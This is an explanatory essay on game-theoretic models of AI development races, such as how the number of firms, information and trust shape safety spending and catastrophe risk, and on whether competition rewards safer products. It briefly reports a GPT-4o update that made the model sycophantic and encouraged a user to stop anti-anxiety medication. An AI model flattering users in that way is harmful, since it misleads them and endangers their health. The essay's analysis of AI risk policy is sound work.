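The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, its capability minus its safety. It loses to a less capable team, with capability 1.0 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.5. The winner's AI then has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

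A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. With e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity without disliking each other if the loser would go out of business.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Skipping precautions often changes who wins when μ is small, but rarely when μ is large, because the teams then differ more in capability. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams might reach it through a race to the bottom, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

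### More teams, and what they know about each other

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

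s = μ/(en)

so disaster risk is 1 − μ/(en). With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each pays less often for its own lack of caution. Doubling the number of teams has the same effect as doubling the enmity. But if μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety, and extra teams do no harm until en exceeds μ.

If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the second team. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3, so the second team cuts its safety. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.4. The second team then gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to cut further. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum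 of 1. Adding teams shrinks the average gap and so makes the leader less safe.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. An extra team makes the others less careful, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. When μ is high enough, the second effect is larger and extra teams reduce the risk.

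The table gives disaster risk calculated from the paper's formulas, with enmity at 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1: no team knows any capability | μ = 1: each knows its own | μ = 1: all know all | μ = 6: no team knows any capability | μ = 6: each knows its own | μ = 6: all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 0% | 0.9% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

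With this enmity and private knowledge, a third team lowers the risk once μ is above 2.67, and five teams are safer than two once μ is above 3.78. With enmity at 1, a third team lowers the risk only when μ is above 5.06. The risk with two teams is about 11 percent or less at the first of these thresholds and about 5 percent or less at the other two, so extra teams mostly help where the risk is already low. Armstrong and colleagues write that at low μ adding teams certainly makes things worse, but in their formula a third team slightly lowers the risk at any μ when enmity is below one seventh.

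Knowing more about teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, as the table shows. At maximum enmity, they are also safer knowing only their own capability than knowing everyone's, although this can reverse when enmity and μ are both low.

In the model, every extra team raises the risk when teams know each other's capabilities. Today's frontier developers are closer to that case than to knowing nothing about each other, because they can compare their released models on public tests. But they know less about each other's unreleased systems, which are the ones they are racing to finish.

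### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety spending lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays arrival. An article about the research from the authors' own school describes AGI as systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level (UChicago Harris, 2026).

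The main comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share into speed, so total spending on speed rises and spending on safety falls. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

A small example with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. It is a simplification, with different equations from the paper's. Each firm puts a share σ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of being first is its part of the industry's total spending on speed, and if it wins, the probability of disaster is σ. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every firm 1. With equal resources, firm i's expected payoff is

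(σᵢ(1 − σᵢ) − Σσⱼ²) / Σσⱼ

where the sums cover all the firms, including i. If each firm chooses its best share given what the others do, all n firms choose

σ = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the disaster risk) | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
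| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

The last column assumes that the other firms do not change their plans. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 from the arrival of AGI, and all four would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that drops out gives up its chance at the prize and still suffers from any disaster the others cause, so it expects to lose 0.27.

In the paper's model, firms have a positive expected payoff from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value to them. Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

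In the example, the critical size is 2 + 1/D firms, where D is each firm's loss from a disaster divided by the value of winning. The critical size is three firms when the loss equals the value of winning, four when the loss is half as large, and just over two when it is ten times as large. So if a developer would lose more from a disaster than it would gain by winning, even three developers are too many for the race to be worth running.

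*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the timing of AGI deployment, reaches the more extreme conclusion that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy.

In the example above, the loss from a disaster does not cancel out, because a firm's own caution lowers the risk. Raising that loss from 1 to 10 cuts the share that two firms spend on speed from 20 to 4 percent.

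### More resources for each firm

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives if the market is below a critical size, but raises that risk if the market is larger.

The example follows the same pattern when firms prefer earlier payoffs. Suppose they discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a lone firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI. If each firm then has ten times the resources, the share spent on speed falls from 24 to 21 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 27 to 28 percent with five.

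This happens because the firms' attitude to delay changes at the critical size. With two firms, both expect to gain from AGI, so they spend on speed partly to get it sooner. If they have ten times the resources, AGI comes soon anyway, and they can spend more on safety. With five firms, all expect to lose from AGI, so each holds back a little to postpone it. When AGI is coming soon whatever one firm does, holding back achieves less, so each firm spends a larger share on speed.

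The changes in risk are small in this example, even with ten times the resources. The time to AGI changes far more, falling from about 21 years to a little over two when there are two firms. Giving a few developers more computing power could therefore make AGI slightly safer when it arrives but leave much less time to prepare for it.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much competition speeds up developers and splits the cause into parts. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent of the total, and the rest is used to serve customers.

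In Gan's model, safety spending is fixed, so developers affect safety only through their pace. A slower pace gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before AI reaches each new level, but it also means more months at each level, which adds some risk. In the main case, a slower pace lowers the risk overall.

A catastrophe at one developer destroys the future profits of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, a single developer wins a commercial prize, and developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

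Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, before a developer will accept it. Suppose all three developers slow down together, as under the joint-profit benchmark, where they maximize their combined profit. Waiting costs them only the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, because one of them will get the prize anyway. They accept a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which Gan writes as 0.25 percent.

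A developer that delays alone loses the same 0.25 percent from discounting, plus 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It gets only a third of the safety benefit, because the other two do not slow down. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile for it only if the same delay by all three would lower the hazard by about 8.3 percent (three times 2.75 percent). Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.50 from ignoring two thirds of the hazard, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

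The table gives the main results.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period, in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three developers, common pace that maximizes joint profit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
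| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the probability of catastrophe under racing and under coordination, or about 91 percent of the gap. If developers instead first take full account of the hazard from their own research, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages about 65 percent over the two orders, but no single figure is the true share because each force multiplies the effect of the other.

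The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that three developers choose to put half their computing power into research, so the contest is bound to explain much of their speed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If that probability is below about 12 percent, or takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

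The model also leaves out what customers gain from AI during the takeoff period. This omission and a discount rate of only 3 percent a year make the losses from delay look small. The coordinated pace is nearly a halt in research, which real firms with payrolls and lenders could hardly afford. It is also not a social optimum, because it doesn't account for users' gains or any losses to people outside the industry.

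Gan's results on the number of developers are the most relevant to competition policy. In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Having all three coordinate on a common pace lowers it much further, to 6 percent.

### What changes when a firm is added

The three models differ in what a new firm brings. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a new firm has its own capability and takes nothing from the others. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so an extra firm does not add a dangerous system. In the main comparison by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry's total resources stay the same when a firm enters, so each firm gets less. In Gan's model, developers keep their own computing power when another enters, so the industry's total computing power grows.

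The model with a fixed pool of resources fits a breakup, which divides existing researchers and chips, or a merger, which combines them. Gan's comparison fits the entry of a newcomer with its own money and chips, although a real newcomer may also outbid existing firms for some of their resources. It does not fit a merger, because going from three developers to two in the model removes the third developer's computing power, while a merged company would keep it.

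Gan's result that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows also depends on how the model divides danger among them. The main version assumes that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous with two developers or five, so each developer's research accounts for a smaller share of that danger when there are more of them.

If each developer instead brings a fixed amount of danger, the safety benefit it needs to accept another month of delay changes little as developers are added. By Gan's formula, that benefit is 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so five developers race no harder than two. The total risk still rises with each developer added, at least up to the five Gan calculates, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

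In these models, then, more firms fairly consistently mean more danger, with the exceptions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The reason is less settled, and it affects what would help. If firms race harder because they have more rivals, weakening the competition slows each of them down. If the danger instead comes from having more places where something can go wrong, each additional developer needs good safeguards even if nobody is racing.

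All three models also assume a large reward for being first, and reducing that reward can matter as much as reducing the number of firms. When Gan halves how much the prize depends on arrival dates, the probability of catastrophe with three developers falls from 75 to 49 percent. That is slightly lower than the 53 percent with two developers and the original prize.

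## When rivals wait or stop instead of racing

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm chooses once and cannot react when a rival slows down. Real developers can watch each other and change course, and three models from 2026, each with two firms, allow for this. In these models, competition sometimes adds little danger and can even make firms wait longer than their own profits justify.

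### Stopping because a rival will stop too

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race with no finish line. Two firms develop their technology at the same steady speed. Each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and they go on selling what they have built.

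Another month of development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also carries some chance of losing them all. The firm should continue only while the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster.

This rule gives a lower and an upper bound on how far the technology advances. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival could not move beyond the starting point. The upper bound is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. The result assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress.

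If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the upper bound. Suppose both have reached it and firm A stops. Firm B now faces a rival that will never move again, which is the best case for continuing. But at the upper bound the gain no longer outweighs the risk even in that case, so B stops too. A can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the race. Continuing would not be worth the risk for A even if B stood still, so both firms stop.

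An example with invented numbers shows how much the bounds depend on where profits come from. Suppose the hazard, the chance of disaster per year, is 0.02t after t years of development, so it reaches 20 percent a year after ten years. Suppose also that a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year, however advanced its rival is. Both bounds are then ten years by the paper's formulas. A firm with a close rival develops for no longer than a firm whose rival has stalled, but the probability of disaster within those ten years is still 63 percent.

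Now suppose instead that the firms compete for a fixed total profit, and that a firm's share is

e^(0.2x) / (e^(0.2x) + e^(0.2y))

where x is its own years of development and y is its rival's. A one-year lead gives it 55 percent and a five-year lead gives it 73 percent. The lower bound is now about 3.4 years and the upper bound is 5. The probability of disaster is 11 percent at the lower bound and 22 percent at the upper one, so a close rival can as much as double the risk.

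Fudenberg and Koh call the firm at the lower bound a monopolist, but it still has a competitor with no technology, so the gap between the bounds does not measure the whole effect of competition. Another benchmark is what the firms would do if they maximized their combined profit. Two firms that share a fixed total gain nothing between them from development, so they would stop at the start and run no risk. In the example where both bounds are ten years, suppose a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at a rate of 10 percent a year. Profits then grow at only 10 percent a year when both firms advance together. Their best common stopping date is five years, with a 22 percent risk of disaster instead of 63 percent. In both examples, rivalry makes the firms run more risk than they would if they maximized combined profit, even where the two bounds coincide.

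### Slow detection and distrust

A firm that stops may not be able to prove it quickly. In a second version of the model, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, a firm never gains by stopping alone, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. There are still other equilibria in which both stop.

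Endless racing can sustain itself only if the detection delay is very long. In the paper's main illustration, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a disaster arrives after one unit on average, but the average delay must exceed 15 units. If the hazard is 0.55, the threshold is 6 units, still more than three times the average wait for a disaster. Shorter delays have a milder effect. Both firms may keep racing for a while past the upper bound, because each would like to stop second and gain a lead while the other stands still. When detection is fast, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

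Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. In their illustration, with an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being rational:

- below about 9 percent, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium;
- between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or never;
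- above 17 percent, two rational firms can no longer be certain to race forever, and the highest possible probability that they do falls as trust rises.

These percentages, recalculated from the paper's formulas, are low because the danger in the illustration is extreme and stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing. But with a hazard of 0.55, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to be rational. So distrust does the most harm when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

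Faster detection can also keep firms from stopping when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If a firm takes three units of time on average to detect that its rival has stopped, both can stop at once in equilibrium. If the average delay falls to one unit, they race until disaster in every equilibrium, because each would rather wait a little for proof that the other has stopped. If it falls to half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

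In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about rivals' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Here, the firms instead learn whether a rival has stopped, which usually makes stopping less risky for them too.

The results also depend on whether firms can restart after stopping and whether existing systems stay dangerous. If a firm can restart, the argument for the upper bound fails, because firms might keep racing to avoid a rival's threat to resume. Such threats could also lead firms to stop earlier than the model allows. If existing systems stay dangerous, a high but steady risk does not make firms stop, because they face it either way. Fudenberg and Koh point out that raising the risk uniformly would then prolong the race, since firms that already expect to lose everything have less to protect.

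### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so if that firm pauses there, the danger continues until safety research catches up. Firms can "race" by advancing at top speed or "pace" by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

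Suppose that developing at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Suppose also that safety research moves at half that speed, and that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. With these invented numbers, the paper's formulas give three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | What firms do in equilibrium |
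|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| 5% to 20% | They may race or pace |
| Above 20% | They can pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The 5 percent comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing firms' profits grow at 10 percent a year (40 minus 30), and pacing firms' profits grow half as fast. Racing together therefore adds 5 points of growth, so the firms prefer it if the hazard is below 5 percent. The 20 percent comes from the case where a leader's rival races no matter what. A leader that slows to the pace of safety research gives up half of its 40 percent growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is above 20 percent.

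Between the two cutoffs, both firms would make more money by pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. A leader that slows down loses its lead, and if its rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has gained only a short period of safety. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up because it expects both to pace from then on.

When the hazard is below 5 percent a year, firms race, and would do so even if they could make a binding agreement to pace, because they count only their own lost profits. A hazard of 4 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster in ten years, which most people would call alarming. Competition is not the main problem in this range. An agreement between firms would help in the middle region, but below 5 percent they would pace only if something made them count the harm to everyone else.

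Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. If it moves at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 8 percent, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. At a hazard of 10 percent, where either outcome was possible before, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Pacing is harder when firms start late. Suppose two firms are already above the threshold, the hazard is 10 percent, and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. In the pacing equilibrium, they pause if safety research will catch up within about 3.2 years and race if it will take longer.

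Developers also have models that they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can speed up in secret during the lag, and by the time its rival finds out, it has a lead that the rival cannot close if both then race. In the example, a 10 percent hazard sustains pacing if the lag is no longer than 3.3 years. With a 6 percent hazard, the longest lag is only about eight months. The hazard could therefore be high enough for both firms to prefer pacing and still too low to stop them cheating. (Above 20 percent, pacing survives any lag.)

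This gives firms a reason to let outsiders see their internal progress. The paper mentions embedded evaluators, independent experts working inside a company, as a way to shorten or remove the lag. They would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw and could respond to it.

### Letting a rival take the risk

Choi and colleagues study the release of AI systems rather than their development. Each of two firms can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. If a system is unsafe, releasing it causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays for part of the damage. Release reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Private testing ("beta testing" in the paper) never identifies a safe system as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. If a firm releases first and its system proves safe, the firm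 keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

Rival developers' systems may have correlated risks, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If so, one firm can learn something about its own system's risks from another firm's release.

Choi and colleagues compare competing firms with firms that choose their first-period releases to maximize joint profit. They concentrate on cases where an untested release loses money on average in the first period, since otherwise both firms release at once whether they compete or not. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, they find three regimes:

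- a race to the bottom, where both firms release in the first period although their joint profit would be highest if neither did;
- insufficient entry, where fewer firms release in the first period than would maximize joint profit;
- no distortion, where the risk is so high that neither firm releases in the first period, with or without competition.

A race is easiest to see when private tests are perfect, so that firms learn nothing new from an early release. Suppose the whole market is worth 100 in each period. A system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case a firm with the whole market would lose 470. Releasing alone without a test brings in an average of 80 and costs an average of 94, for an average loss of 14. A firm that waits avoids this loss, but if its rival releases first and both systems are safe, its share in the second period is 30 percent instead of 50.

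If the two risks are independent, both systems are safe with probability 64 percent, so the 20 points of market share that a firm gains by moving first are worth 12.8. This is less than the 14 it would lose, so neither firm wants to release alone. But if the rival is going to release, the two share the market and each bears only half the loss, or 7, so releasing is worthwhile. Either both firms wait or both rush. The paper calls the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out.

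If the systems are identical, both are safe with probability 80 percent and the advantage is worth 16, so each firm now releases early whatever its rival does. Getting ahead of a rival is worth nothing if the rival's system turns out to be unsafe, since the rival will have to stay out of the market anyway. Similar technologies make a race more likely because a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a rival that also has one.

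Similarity can have the opposite effect when private tests are imperfect. Suppose the systems are identical, tests catch 85 percent of unsafe systems, the first firm keeps only 55 percent of the market, and an unsafe release costs 500. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 30 | 24 |
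| Firm waits | 36 | 26 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. It would rather the rival release first, because it then learns whether its own system is safe without running the experiment itself, and loses only a few points of market share. Both firms therefore wait and earn 26, although both would earn 30 if they both released early. If the first firm to release kept 70 percent of the market, both would release early, because the second firm would lose more from its smaller share than it gained from the information.

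"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the firms' profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, welfare is usually highest if neither firm releases in the first period, so the public may gain when firms wait for each other. Waiting helps less if the private tests are poor, because both firms then release in the second period knowing little more than before. A firm can also learn from its rival's accident, but only after the accident has harmed someone.

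### What happens with a third firm

None of the three papers solves its model for three firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the upper bound extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops knows the remaining firms will see it stop and then stop too, but they do not extend the lower bound. The upper bound depends on how profits change with the number of firms, and so does the first release in Qi's model.

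If each firm's own development raises its profit at 20 percent a year regardless of how many rivals it has, the bound stays at ten years. In the contest for a fixed total, the bound rises with the number of firms, because a firm that is level with its rivals has a smaller share when there are more of them and so has more to win. The table extends the earlier contest to n equal firms, for which the bound is 10 × (1 − 1/n) years.

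| Firms | Latest stopping point, in years | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 22% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 47% |

As in Qi's model, the second firm makes the largest difference and each later one adds less. But these figures are limits, and firms may stop before reaching them, so a higher limit for three firms does not prove that they would go further than two.

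The limit also assumes that every firm can see and trust every other, which gets harder as firms enter. The danger remains if even one firm carries on. If a developer thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to stop when the others do, and treats their decisions as independent, it can be 90 percent confident that all will stop with one rival, 81 percent with two and 66 percent with four. This is a separate reason to expect trouble from more developers, whatever their market shares. It is a weaker reason to limit their number if the new firm is open about its work and one of the existing firms is not.

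A third firm could make pacing harder or easier to sustain. One more firm might speed up in secret. But if a three-firm race would be less profitable for each firm than a two-firm race, the threat of a race would be a stronger deterrent to speeding up.

The effect on release timing is just as uncertain. With three similar systems, two firms can learn from one release, so each firm is more tempted to let another go first. But if two firms are about to release, the third would bear only a third of the first-period loss by joining them, and might get very little of the market by waiting. Whether it waits depends on how much of the market is left for latecomers, which a two-firm model cannot determine.

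## When competition rewards safer products

In the models described so far, customers never compare two AI systems and choose the safer one. A developer that skimps on testing may cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't lose sales to a more careful rival. People who think competition improves safety expect such a developer to lose sales.

Zuckerberg (2026), Meta's chief executive, made this argument three days after Amodei called for pacing. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, so developers have a strong incentive to fix them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, and a misaligned one does something other than what its user wants.) He expects any developer that neglects alignment to fall behind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, agreed, calling the trade-off between speed and safe products "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,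 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise run as fast as they can. But much of the time that safety work takes is spent finding out whether a product is unsafe.

The subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. They make the milder claim that a competitive market already allows for responsibility and genuine progress. But a market can allow a company to be careful without making care profitable.

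Making a product safer is profitable only if buyers value safety, can judge it and can switch suppliers, and if the developer bears the cost of failure. The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| | Coding agent that deletes files | Model that helps a criminal | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers judge the risk? | Common faults, yes; rare ones, no | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| Do they value safety? | Yes | The criminal wants the help | Yes, but one buyer's choice barely changes the risk |
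| Can they switch? | Usually, at some cost | The victim may not be a customer | Switching does not protect them |
| Does the developer bear the cost? | Mostly, through lost sales | Only through liability or bad publicity | Only a small part |

### Faults that hurt the buyer

Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying a customer's data, which would cost the customer $500,000. The expected loss is $500 a year, so a customer who knows the odds will pay $500 a year less for this agent than for one without the fault. The developer can therefore gain up to $500 a year per customer by fixing the fault, even if no court would make it pay for the damage.

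A monopolist has some of this incentive too, since it can charge more for a better product. But if its product has a fault, it loses only the customers who would rather go without AI than put up with it. A developer with a comparable competitor also loses everyone who prefers the safer product. The first good alternative creates much of this pressure, so a fifth developer probably adds less than a second, just as it adds less to the race in Qi's model.

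When customers can switch easily, developers have less reason to rush, and they lose more business if their products are faulty. A supplier whose customers are locked in can get away with more faults.

Meta's delay of its personal agent, Muse, fits this case. Zuckerberg says Meta held Muse back for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same, because it was right "for people and for us". Users trust a personal agent with sensitive details, so they would be among the first to suffer from poor security. Meta's best model was also several points behind the leaders on Epoch's index, so Meta may have had less to lose by waiting than a company in first place.

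There is little evidence that business customers choose AI suppliers for their safety. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) suggests that corporate leaders may be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT because they consider Grok riskier, but he gives no purchasing data. He also assumes that the models are otherwise similar. It is less clear whether a bank would accept a weaker or more expensive model because it was safer.

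There is a little more evidence about consumers. Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on military use in a dispute with the Pentagon. In the days that followed, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Some people may have downloaded the app to reward the refusal, and others because they had just heard of it. Either way, the dispute did not show them how often Claude fails or how well it resists misuse.

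### What buyers cannot see

The $500 incentive depends on buyers knowing the odds. If they think the chance of losing their data is 1 in 10,000, they will pay only $50 more for a safe version, and the developer has no commercial reason to spend more than that.

Customers learn about common faults from experience. A team that gives an agent 50 tasks a day will see a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks about every 20 days, but a failure that happens once in a million tasks would take about 55 years to appear, on average. Ten thousand such teams would together see the rarer failure about every two days. Reputation can therefore warn buyers about rare faults, but only if the affected customers report them, and a company that lost its data may be too embarrassed to do so.

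Rivals can also expose each other's faults. Amodei discourages this, and said in September that it is "very tempting to attack your competitor" after an incident but more responsible to examine one's own record. Such restraint may make developers more willing to admit to incidents, but it removes one way for buyers to learn which product is safer.

Firms compete on the qualities that buyers observe and tend to neglect the others. Imagine a developer with 100 engineers to divide between reliability, which buyers notice, and safeguards against misuse, which they don't. If x engineers work on reliability, they bring in A√x in sales, and the rest save the company B√(100 − x) in legal claims and bad publicity. (The square roots mean that each extra engineer adds less than the one before.) Profit is highest when

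x / (100 − x) = (A/B)²

If A is twice B, the developer puts 80 engineers on reliability and 20 on safeguards. If a rival then enters and customers become more willing to leave, so that A doubles, the best split becomes 94 to 6. The product becomes more reliable and easier to misuse, but its buyers notice only the gain in reliability.

If the developer could simply hire more engineers, it would have no reason to shrink the safeguards team. The conflict is greatest over things money can't quickly buy, such as time before a release.

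Outside testing can reveal product qualities that buyers can't see for themselves. Zuckerberg supports such testing and wants a larger and more diverse group of independent evaluators. But test results change what people buy only if people care about them.

The developer in the example neglects a quality that buyers don't see. Competition does more damage when firms can profit from making such a quality worse. The law professor Maurice Stucke gives privacy as an example in *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Many online services depend on behavioral advertising, which uses personal data to target each user. Stucke cites a figure from the UK competition authority that firms make about 70 percent less revenue if they give up this advertising while their rivals keep it. A company that wants to respect privacy may therefore be unable to afford to,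 and a new rival with the same business model is one more company collecting data. Stucke calls this "toxic competition" and expects AI to make the profiling more precise.

Users may even enjoy behavior that harms them. Stucke describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree. The model encouraged one user to stop taking an anti-anxiety medication. OpenAI called such behavior a blind spot. If people prefer a model that agrees with them, customer choice won't correct this fault and may reward it.

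Stucke wants stronger privacy laws, and expects competition to improve privacy more often once they are in place. He notes that when Apple required apps to ask clearly for permission to track people, most users refused. This suggests people value privacy when the choice is plain. But refusing had no visible downside for them, so their choice doesn't show how much they would pay for privacy.

### Harm to strangers

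A model that helps a thief break into a bank does what its user asks, so it is not misaligned in the sense used in Zuckerberg's post. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he wrote a month earlier, defines alignment as making agents share a person's goals and values rather than the company's, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

Zuckerberg wants to counter misuse by giving defenders more computing power than attackers, giving governments early copies of models still in training, and controlling dangerous physical materials more tightly. These may be good ideas, but none depends on customers choosing a safer product.

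Honest businesses have more reason to care about harm to others, because it can also hurt the business. A hospital that injures a patient by following bad advice from an AI system may have to pay compensation, so it has a reason to demand a safer system. Frazier expects insurers, board members and chief executives to examine a model's risks before signing a contract. The hospital's self-interest partly protects patients, who never chose the system. A criminal has no such interest and may look for the supplier with the weakest safeguards.

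Liability can make a developer count losses to people who aren't its customers as well. Suppose there is again a 1 in 1,000 chance per customer each year of a $500,000 theft, but from a bank that is not a customer. Preventing the theft is worth $500 per customer each year to society, but nothing to a developer that never has to pay for it. If the bank has a 10 percent chance of tracing the theft to the model and winning in court, preventing it is worth $50 to the developer.

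Insurance turns that uncertain future claim into a bill due this year. For a developer with a million customers, a premium that just covered the expected claims would be $50 million. Better safeguards that cost $20 million and halve the risk would save $25 million in premiums, so they are worth installing even if no customer notices. If the bank's chance of winning is only 5 percent, the saving falls to $12.5 million and the safeguards cost more than they save. The insurer must also be able to check the safeguards, because a developer that pays the same premium whatever it does has less reason to be careful.

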